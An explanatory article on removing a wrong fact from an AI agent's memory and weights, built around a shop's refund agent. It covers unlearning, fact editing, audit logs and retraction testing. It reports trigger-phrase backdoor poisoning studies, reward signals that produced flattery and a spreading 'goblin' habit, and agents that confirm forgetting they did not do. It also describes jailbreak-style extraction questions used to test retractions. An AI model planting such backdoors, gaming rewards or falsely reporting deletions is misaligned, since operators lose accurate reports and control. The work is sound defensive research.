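OpenAI could reverse the update before it understood the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. No single bad document would have explained this, so searching for one would have delayed the repair.

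Retraining without the bad data keeps the good examples but takes more computing. In the MemoRepair tests by Zhao and colleagues, fully retraining a skill took 8.4 times as much computing as the least demanding approximate method, though more of the retrained skills passed their checks (92.5% against 84.9%). Retraining also depends on a complete list of what to leave out. If the shop drops the supplier's page but keeps S1 and the refunds approved under R1, the new model can learn the 60 days again. The dependency edges in the memory store help complete that list if each training example is labelled with the entries it came from.

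### How SISA reduces the retraining

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain less in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into shards that have no documents in common.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and exchange nothing between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
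4. When a question arrives, put it to every model and combine their answers.

To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, one bad document means retraining one model on 5% of the data. If k bad documents are spread at random, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (19/20)ᵏ, so the expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

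| Bad documents | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

SISA therefore saves a lot when the error is confined to one document and almost nothing when many documents repeat it.

Slices reduce retraining somewhat further. Suppose each shard has ten slices, and each stage of training makes the same number of passes over all the slices so far. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of work, for a total of 55. If the bad document is in slice 8, the developer starts from the weights saved before that slice and repeats the last three stages, which take 27 units. Averaged over all ten positions, the repeated work is 70% of the shard's training, so removing one document takes 3.5% of the original effort instead of 5%.

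The shop could also put everything from one supplier in the same shard, so that 20 bad pages from that supplier affect only one model. But then only one model in 20 would be trained on the supplier's terms, and the other 19 would outvote it. SISA works better for patterns that recur throughout the data than for facts that appear once.

Accuracy can suffer as well, because each model is trained on less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA didn't affect accuracy on simple tasks, but that complex tasks needed additional methods to limit the loss. Majority voting also suits classification better than other tasks, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) introduces new ways to combine the models' answers for tasks such as estimating sums and counts. Answers are also hard to combine when a language model writes whole sentences, and the shop would have to run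 20 models for every reply. SISA has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, to make it behave as though it had never seen certain examples. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the aim as

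minimise ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r),

where θ is the weights, D_f is the set of examples to forget, and D_r is a set whose knowledge should survive. The term ℓ_f penalises remembering the first set, ℓ_r penalises damage to the second, and λ sets the balance between them. Fan and colleagues group twelve methods by how they make the model forget:

- **Divergence** pushes the model's predictions on the forgotten examples away from what they used to be. If it pushes too far, the model can collapse.
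- **Representation misalignment** disturbs the internal state that the forgotten text produces, for instance by steering it towards a random direction.
- **Rejection** trains the model to refuse or to say that it doesn't know.

None of these teaches the model that the window is 30 days. After unlearning, the agent still needs the corrected entry from the store.

Fan and colleagues tested the methods mainly on hazardous biological knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter model. They found that multiple-choice tests often overstated success, because a model can fail to pick the right option and still reveal the knowledge in an open-ended answer. Divergence methods were generally more robust when further training included some of the forgotten material, while representation misalignment was more robust to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A shop that fine-tunes its model every month may expose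 it to both kinds of training if old refund logs get into the new data.

### When compression brings the knowledge back

Forgotten knowledge can also return without further training. Developers often quantise a model before they deploy it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so quantisation erases the change.

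*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) found that quantisation often weakens unlearning when the unlearning spreads small changes over all the weights. Its method freezes the original model and concentrates the changes in an adapter, so that more of the effect survives. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that quantisation weakens the forgetting more than it weakens the model's general usefulness, so the quantised model can seem to work normally while it gives the old answer.

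Newer methods do better, but not on every kind of text. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books from the MUSE benchmark. After four-bit quantisation, the score for repeating the forgotten news word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowing its content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for the books.

The choice of measure also affects the result. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 150 unlearned models on 20 measures. On some measures based on matching text, many models scored lower after quantisation, possibly because compression had damaged their answers rather than improved the forgetting. The shop has to test the compressed model that customers will use, and include questions that the model should still answer correctly.

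### Editing a fact, or overriding it

Fact editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model completes one statement differently. ROME, a well-known method published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, locates a layer that helps the model recall a fact about a subject and calculates a small change to that layer. In the shop's case, the model would then complete "this supplier takes returns within" with "30 days". The edit takes little compute and doesn't require the original training documents, but someone has to state exactly which fact is wrong and what should replace it.

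The edit changes F1, but no dependency edge leads from F1 to R1. The model may have learned to approve day-45 refunds from examples of approvals, and it can do so without being able to state the return window. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could recall the new fact but did very badly on questions that combined it with other facts. Roi Cohen and colleagues found the same year that editing methods didn't consistently update related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt scored best on their test. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are a reason to check an edited fact's consequences, but they don't measure how often current methods fail.

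The memory store already puts the correct value in the prompt. The correction takes effect at once, the shop can withdraw it, and the entry keeps its provenance. Models usually followed the labelled corrections in Gracia's tests, but the prompt contained both versions, so the tests don't show how well a correction overrides a value held only in the weights. The override fails whenever retrieval misses the entry. The shop should therefore have its software fetch the return window before every refund decision instead of letting the model decide whether to look it up.

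### Poisoned documents that state no rule

So far the shop has known which claim was wrong. A harmful habit can also enter the weights from documents that never state it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

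Ordinary tests would probably miss such a habit, because the model behaves normally without the phrase. Further training on clean data may not remove it quickly. In a separate experiment, the phrase made a model switch from English to German. Clean training weakened this effect slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the bad documents.

The tested behaviour was simple and fairly harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant. The experiment measured how many documents an attack needs but did not test how well they could pass a filter.

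With SISA, if 250 documents were spread at random over 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain some, so removing them would mean retraining every model. However, each model would have seen only about 12 of the documents. If the absolute number of documents matters for these models too, the attack might fail, but that is a guess from experiments on single models.

### Traits that pass through filtered outputs

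Developers often train one model on text written by another, and filtering that text doesn't always stop unwanted traits from passing between them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's choice more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. The filter was therefore substantial, but the data contained no sentences about animals for it to remove.

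Follow-up studies suggest that the effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open-weight models only when they trained an adapter, not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the adapter's size and on the prompt. In one case, training raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the trained model's share was only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation applies there.

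*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds in which each model trained the next. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students became more likely to name related traits as well as the teacher's own, for example in tests with 30 favourite colours. A developer who checks only for the teacher's known preference could miss the related traits.

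Attribution might help because it doesn't depend on what the text means. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on three models, with three animals per model. An approximation of influence functions worked best. For a Qwen model that had learned to prefer dogs, training on the 30% of samples with the highest scores was enough to produce the full effect, and removing high-scoring samples reduced it sharply. The method worked less well for elephants on the same model. On another model, OLMo, ranking whole samples gave almost no information except for dogs.

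Selecting individual tokens worked better than selecting samples. The most effective method was to find the few tokens on which differently trained teachers disagree, but this requires several versions of the teacher, which a developer who downloads a dataset won't have. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another. A developer can't tell in advance whether a method's ranking is good and has to retrain to find out.

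### How OpenAI traced its goblins

A developer with full records can sometimes trace a habit to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI followed the habit back in several steps:

1. It compared ordinary use across ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5% of all responses but accounted for 66.7% of the goblins.
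2. It compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.
3. It tracked the words during training. They became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the condition that OpenAI rewarded.
4. It searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the words. The company describes a loop in which models write rewarded outputs, some of those outputs become training examples, and later models use the words even more.

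In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit. The instruction only overrides the habit, and OpenAI's account includes a command that lets users remove the instruction and allow the creature words back.

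This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't report an experiment that retrained the same model without the reward. Still, the comparisons all point to the same source. OpenAI could make them because it had kept the outputs, rewards and conditions from training, and because "goblin" is a rare word that software can count. A word filter still needs care, because OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The shop would find a wrong refund habit harder to trace, because an approval on day 45 looks much like an approval on day 20.

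### When a rule should stay in the store

The shop should keep a rule in the store if a single correction could make it wrong. This includes rules that contain a price, date or limit, rules that rest on a few cases, and rules that depend on an outside source. R1 belongs in the store on all three counts. Training is better for general skills that many independent examples support, such as reading an order record or asking for a missing order number, because no single source could make those skills wrong.

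Training a single rule into the weights usually saves little. Suppose including R1 adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each prompt, and the agent uses it 1,000 times a day. Training it in would save about $37 a year. If a retraction costs $500 in retraining and tests, its expected cost exceeds that saving once the chance of a retraction within the year is above about 7%, without counting any wrong refunds the shop makes.

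If the shop later trains on the agent's transcripts, the model learns R1 from the approvals even without the rule's text, so keeping R1 in the store isn't enough. If the audit log covers facts as well as rules, the shop can use it to leave out transcripts that relied on unverified or retracted entries. Training an adapter is also safer than changing the original weights. If the shop had done so on 1 May, it could have detached the adapter on 10 May to restore its April model, then trained a new adapter on the transcripts that were still sound.

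## Testing a retraction and keeping the audit record

By the evening of 10 May, the shop has withdrawn F1, rebuilt what it could and set up a record to stop the 60-day claim from coming back. Someone now has to judge whether the retraction is complete, and the agent's own assurance is poor evidence that it is. In the conversations that Xie and colleagues fed to memory systems, the assistant confirms every request to forget, yet hardly any of those requests passed all their tests.

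### A baseline from before the retraction

A correct answer after the retraction is evidence that the retraction worked only if the agent answered "60 days" before it. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each conversation, one with the requests to forget and one with small talk in their place. For most requests, a system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state the fact in the small-talk version.

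*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compares two matched agents, one that learned a secret code and then deleted the message containing it, and one that never saw the code. When asked one direct question, the first agent revealed the code in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another, because a stored summary still contained it. The second agent never produced the code, so guessing can't explain the result.

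The shop can use both comparisons if it saves a copy of the store before it changes anything.

| Copy of the agent | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Before the retraction | Which questions bring out the 60-day figure |
| After the retraction | How many of those questions still do |
| With F1 and everything derived from it left out from the start | How often the model says "60 days" without having learned it from F1 |

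The third copy matters because 60 days is a plausible return window, so an agent could guess it. Suppose the agent gives the old figure in 45 of 50 answers before the retraction and in three of 50 afterwards, and the third copy also gives it in three of 50. The remaining errors are probably guesses. The shop still has to prevent them, for instance by having the agent look up the return window before each answer, but searching the memory store for leftover copies of the old figure won't help.

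### The questions

| Test | Example | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How long do customers have to return this supplier's goods? | 30 days |
| Paraphrase | Is seven weeks too late to send this back? | Yes |
| False premise | Since I have 60 days, can I post it in week six? | The agent corrects the premise |
| Consequence | Can the customer still return order 17? | No, the window closed on 2 May |
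| Task | Handle a refund request for goods returned on day 45 | The agent doesn't approve it under the standard terms |
| Nearby case | Handle the same request for day 20 | The agent approves it |
| Unrelated entry | When did order 17 reach the customer? | 2 April |
| History | What return window was on file on 20 April? | 60 days, which the shop later found to be wrong |
| New information | The supplier announces 45 days from 1 September | The agent uses 45 days from that date |

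The last four rows detect an agent that would otherwise pass by refusing every question. With whole conversations in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 81 of Xie and colleagues' questions about facts it should have kept. In 66 of those failures, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

Before it runs the test, the shop should write down which results count as a pass and decide where "I don't know" is acceptable. It should also record separately whether the agent noticed the change and whether the new value is right, as MemShift does. For R1, the task row can reuse the replays from the rule audit.

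Asking a wider range of questions is probably more useful than questioning the system at length. Of the 3,088 recoveries across Saleh and colleagues' tests, 3,081 came on the first question. But they used only seven fixed question templates, so a more inventive questioner might gain more from persisting. If the retracted entry is private, the test should also include attempts to extract it. Xie and colleagues use indirect questions, role play, jailbreak phrases, yes-or-no guesses and questions that combine several facts.

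### Checking retrieval as well as answers

The shop should log which entries the system retrieves for every question. The exposure rate is the share of test queries for which the system retrieves an entry that should no longer be used. This rate can be high even when every answer is right.

| | The answer is correct | The answer relies on 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval leaves F1 out | The question passes | The figure came from elsewhere, such as a summary, a cache, the weights or a guess |
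| Retrieval returns F1 | The model ignored F1 this time, but the filter failed | The filter failed |

A pass in the top left cell can still be luck, because a different question might retrieve a surviving copy. *MemCut* measures this by asking each question twice, once through the system's own retrieval and once after giving the model all the surviving evidence. In a store that retrieves whole sessions, after the researchers deleted the entries stating the facts, four models answered 17% to 29% of questions through retrieval and 97% to 99% when given the evidence. The shop can run the same check by giving the model everything in the store that mentions the supplier and asking for the return window.

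A text search for the old value is not enough to confirm a retraction. Saleh and colleagues split a code into three labelled parts, stored them as separate entries and gave the model the rule for joining them. The full code appeared nowhere, but the agents' recovery rate was still 62% to 99%, depending on the model and test set.

The scoring software can also hide a failure. In one of their experiments, the models were told to put the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scorer read a different field. Two models scored zero recoveries, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The shop should keep the raw replies and any tool calls, and search both for the old value.

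### Repeating the test

A retraction can pass a test one day and fail it the next. LightMem, for example, updates and merges its entries offline, so a same-day test may miss the effect. The shop should therefore repeat the whole test in a new session, after the next memory consolidation, after the next crawl of outside pages, and after any restoration from a backup. It can trigger the new session, consolidation and crawl on a test copy instead of waiting for them.

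The copy also protects the real store, because an agent may save what it reads in the test questions, including "since I have 60 days". The agent should still be able to save to the copy, so that the shop can see whether this happens. Saleh and colleagues took 76 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B had revealed a deleted secret and asked again in a fresh session. The model revealed the secret in all 76 cases when it had been allowed to save its earlier answer, and in 64 when it had not. Saving had little or no consistent effect on the two other models.

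### What zero failures can show

Suppose the agent passes every question. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

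In the tests by Shen and colleagues, agents took no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials with a filter on revoked entries. The formula gives 3/1,620, or about 0.19%. But those trials came from nine scenarios, each repeated 180 times with nine models, two memory configurations and ten runs. More repetitions give better evidence about those nine scenarios and very little about a tenth, in which the wording of the policy or the way the store splits it might defeat the filter. For a claim about new scenarios, the sample size is nine:

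1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%.

If the filter failed in 28% of all scenarios, it would still have a 5% chance of working in all nine scenarios picked at random. (The shortcut 3/n gives 33% because it is less accurate for small n.) The 28% figure assumes that the nine tested scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, but the researchers chose them.

The truth usually lies between these two extremes. If ρ is the correlation between trials from the same scenario and m is the number of trials in each, the trials are worth roughly

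n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 1,620, m = 180 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 86 trials, and the bound is about 3.5%. A run with no failures can't reveal ρ, but the trials without a defence suggest that scenarios differ greatly, because agents took the unsafe action in none of the trials in one scenario and 94.4% in another.

These bounds use only the count of failures and ignore how the filter works. The 28% is therefore a limit on what we can conclude from the count, not an estimate of how often the filter fails.

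Xie and colleagues handle related questions by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions to calculate their intervals. This method, the cluster bootstrap, doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample also has none and the interval has no width. Saleh and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting only the observed result when every pair of agents gives the same difference.

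The unit the shop should count depends on the claim it wants to test. To show that its retraction procedure fails less than 5% of the time, it needs 59 different retractions without a failure; 59 questions about F1 would not be enough. If it finds a failure and repairs the cause, it should also test the repair with new questions, because a repair can fit the old ones too closely.

### The audit record

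The test results belong in a permanent record of the retraction, which might look like this.

| Field | Entry for 10 May |
|---|---|
| Retracted entry | F1, "This supplier takes returns within 60 days" |
| Decision | The refund manager, at 10:00 |
| Evidence | Saved copy and hash of the supplier's corrected page |
| Cascade | B1, S1, three refund judgements and R1, with the version of the dependency graph that the software searched |
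| Rebuilt | B1, S1 and the three judgements |
| Withdrawn without a replacement | R1 |
| Actions not undone | A refund paid on day 45 of another order; an email promising a customer 60 days |
| Tests | Questions, raw replies, retrieved entries, model version and the date of each repeat |

The version of the dependency graph is easy to leave out of the record. If another entry based on F1 turns up in August, the shop can use that version to check whether the edge was missing in May or the search failed to follow it. The row on actions should record what the shop decided about each action.

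*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists fields from compliance guidance that would suit most steps: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the step, the data involved and how sensitive they are, the operation, the outcome of any policy check, and a protected timestamp. The software should record these fields as each step happens, because a summary written at the end of the day depends on memory, and the repair itself changes the store.

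The record is more useful if the shop decides beforehand what it should prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies a policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for the verdict. "We fixed the returns problem" fails that standard. "From 11 to 31 May, the agent paid no refund for this supplier's goods returned after day 30, according to the bank's and the warehouse's records" meets most of it, once the shop adds the policy version. One such refund would contradict the claim. If the records show none, they support the claim only if they cover every refund. Otherwise, the claim remains undecided.

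### What an append-only log proves

An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or remove them. To make changes detectable, each entry includes a hash that also covers the previous one:

hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing the entry for 10 May would change its hash, which would no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. Updating that entry to match would change its hash too, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ*, an authorisation system for agents, also numbers its entries, so its checking software can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

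Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere would expose this, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people must trust the operator if the operator keeps the log. The shop could send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service each night. The log and that timestamp together prove that an entry existed in this form by that night.

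A valid seal on an audit record doesn't prove that the entry is true. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. None protected its records with more than a seal it computed itself. When the researchers made a framework write false records, its seal still passed verification.

A valid log can also be incomplete. *Hearsay* describes an ordinary run of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, in which an outside ledger held four messages and the framework's own record held only the last two. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Few agent systems keep even tamper-evident logs, as Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in their survey.

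To detect omissions, the shop needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's list of refunds. A refund missing from the agent's log suggests an omitted record, and a log entry with no matching payment suggests a failed or invented action. Having a language model make the comparison is risky, because the models acting as examiners in *Hearsay* overestimated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

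### When a customer asks for erasure

Most of the record for 10 May concerns a supplier's terms, but the refund and the email involve customers. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including when the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. If one of these customers is disputing a refund, the shop may have grounds to keep the relevant records. But it can't keep every conversation forever just in case an audit is useful later.

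An append-only log makes erasure difficult, since removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Engineers have proposed several partial remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | The software encrypts each person's data with its own key and destroys the key on request | Copies of the key may survive in backups, and unencrypted copies of the data may survive elsewhere |
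| Keyed hash | The log holds a code computed from the data and a secret key | Anyone with the key can test guesses, and the code matches only the exact original text |
| Content-free marker | The log says that the shop erased an entry, when and on what grounds | Nobody can check the original decision, and the marker can't recognise the data if it returns |

*aiAuthZ* combines encryption with markers. When a retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and logs the clearance. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, not the encrypted text. If the software computes the digest without a secret, anyone can recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches. *Right to History* (2026) describes separate keys for a similar log but leaves building them to future work.

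Saleh and colleagues tested a keyed hash as a filter on new entries. It stopped agents from saving a deleted code again but didn't affect copies already in the store, so the recovery rate didn't change.

A keyed hash doesn't make the data anonymous while the shop holds the key and can link the code to a customer. The shop would need legal advice on whether destroying the key counts as erasure. The shop could more simply keep names, addresses and message texts out of the log from the start. The log can refer to each customer by a random number, and a separate, editable table can link numbers to people. Erasing a customer's row in that table leaves the history of F1 intact but no longer linked to the customer, provided the remaining details, such as an unusual order, don't identify them.

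### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the current start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

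The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both lists. A company whose system is on either list should not treat Article 12 as a general exemption from erasure. *Right to History* suggests that logging duties may override some requests, but a duty to record an event doesn't automatically justify keeping every personal detail in it. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, as Zhao points out, so a company could comply and still be unable to show that a retraction worked.

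### Five requirements for a memory store

The survey of memory security by Lin and colleagues combines many of these demands in a proposal called verifiable memory governance. The proposal has five requirements, each with a formal definition and a suggested measure. The survey doesn't test the whole set on a working system, but researchers have tested some parts separately.

| Requirement | Suggested measure | Evidence so far |
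|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation: every entry has an authenticated source and passes a check before storage | Share of planted entries that survive | Sharma's signatures stopped direct insertion, but not false entries from a legitimate session |
| Provenance visibility: every entry can be traced to the original write | Share of traceable entries | Tether stored 66% to 100% of stated dependencies, depending on when the user stated them |
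| Principal-scoped retrieval: each user or agent gets only the entries it may see | Rate of leaks between users | Researchers have demonstrated leaks |
| Rollback: the system can restore an exact earlier state | Time to repair and share of harmful entries found | Tracing works in fixed document collections, with little testing in changing memories |
| Verified forgetting: questions can't recover deleted content | Tests for reappearance | Most systems fail, though Saleh and colleagues recovered nothing when complete provenance guided the deletion |

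Verified forgetting requires that, for any deleted content, the probability that a question exposes it is at most ε. By the earlier formula, 300 independent questions without a failure support an ε of about 1%, but only for the kind of questions in the test.

Lin and colleagues also argue that forgetting needs rollback, rollback needs provenance, and provenance needs authorised writes. Forgetting clearly needs provenance, because the system can't delete copies it can't find. The link between forgetting and rollback is weaker, since the shop could follow the edges from F1 and delete the cascade without restoring an old state.

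Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, overlaps with this list. Its Top 10 for agentic applications includes memory and context poisoning, and its Agent Memory Guard project offers integrity checks, policy enforcement, snapshots and rollback. Integrity checks have the most evidence, including evidence of the limit Sharma found. Lin and colleagues report that few studies have tested deletion, rollback and tracing end to end in memories that keep changing.

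Lin and colleagues define rollback as exact restoration, which can conflict with verified forgetting. Restoring a snapshot from 1 May would bring back F1 and R1, along with any personal data that customers have since asked the shop to erase. The shop would then have to reapply the changes made after 1 May from the audit record and run the acceptance test again.
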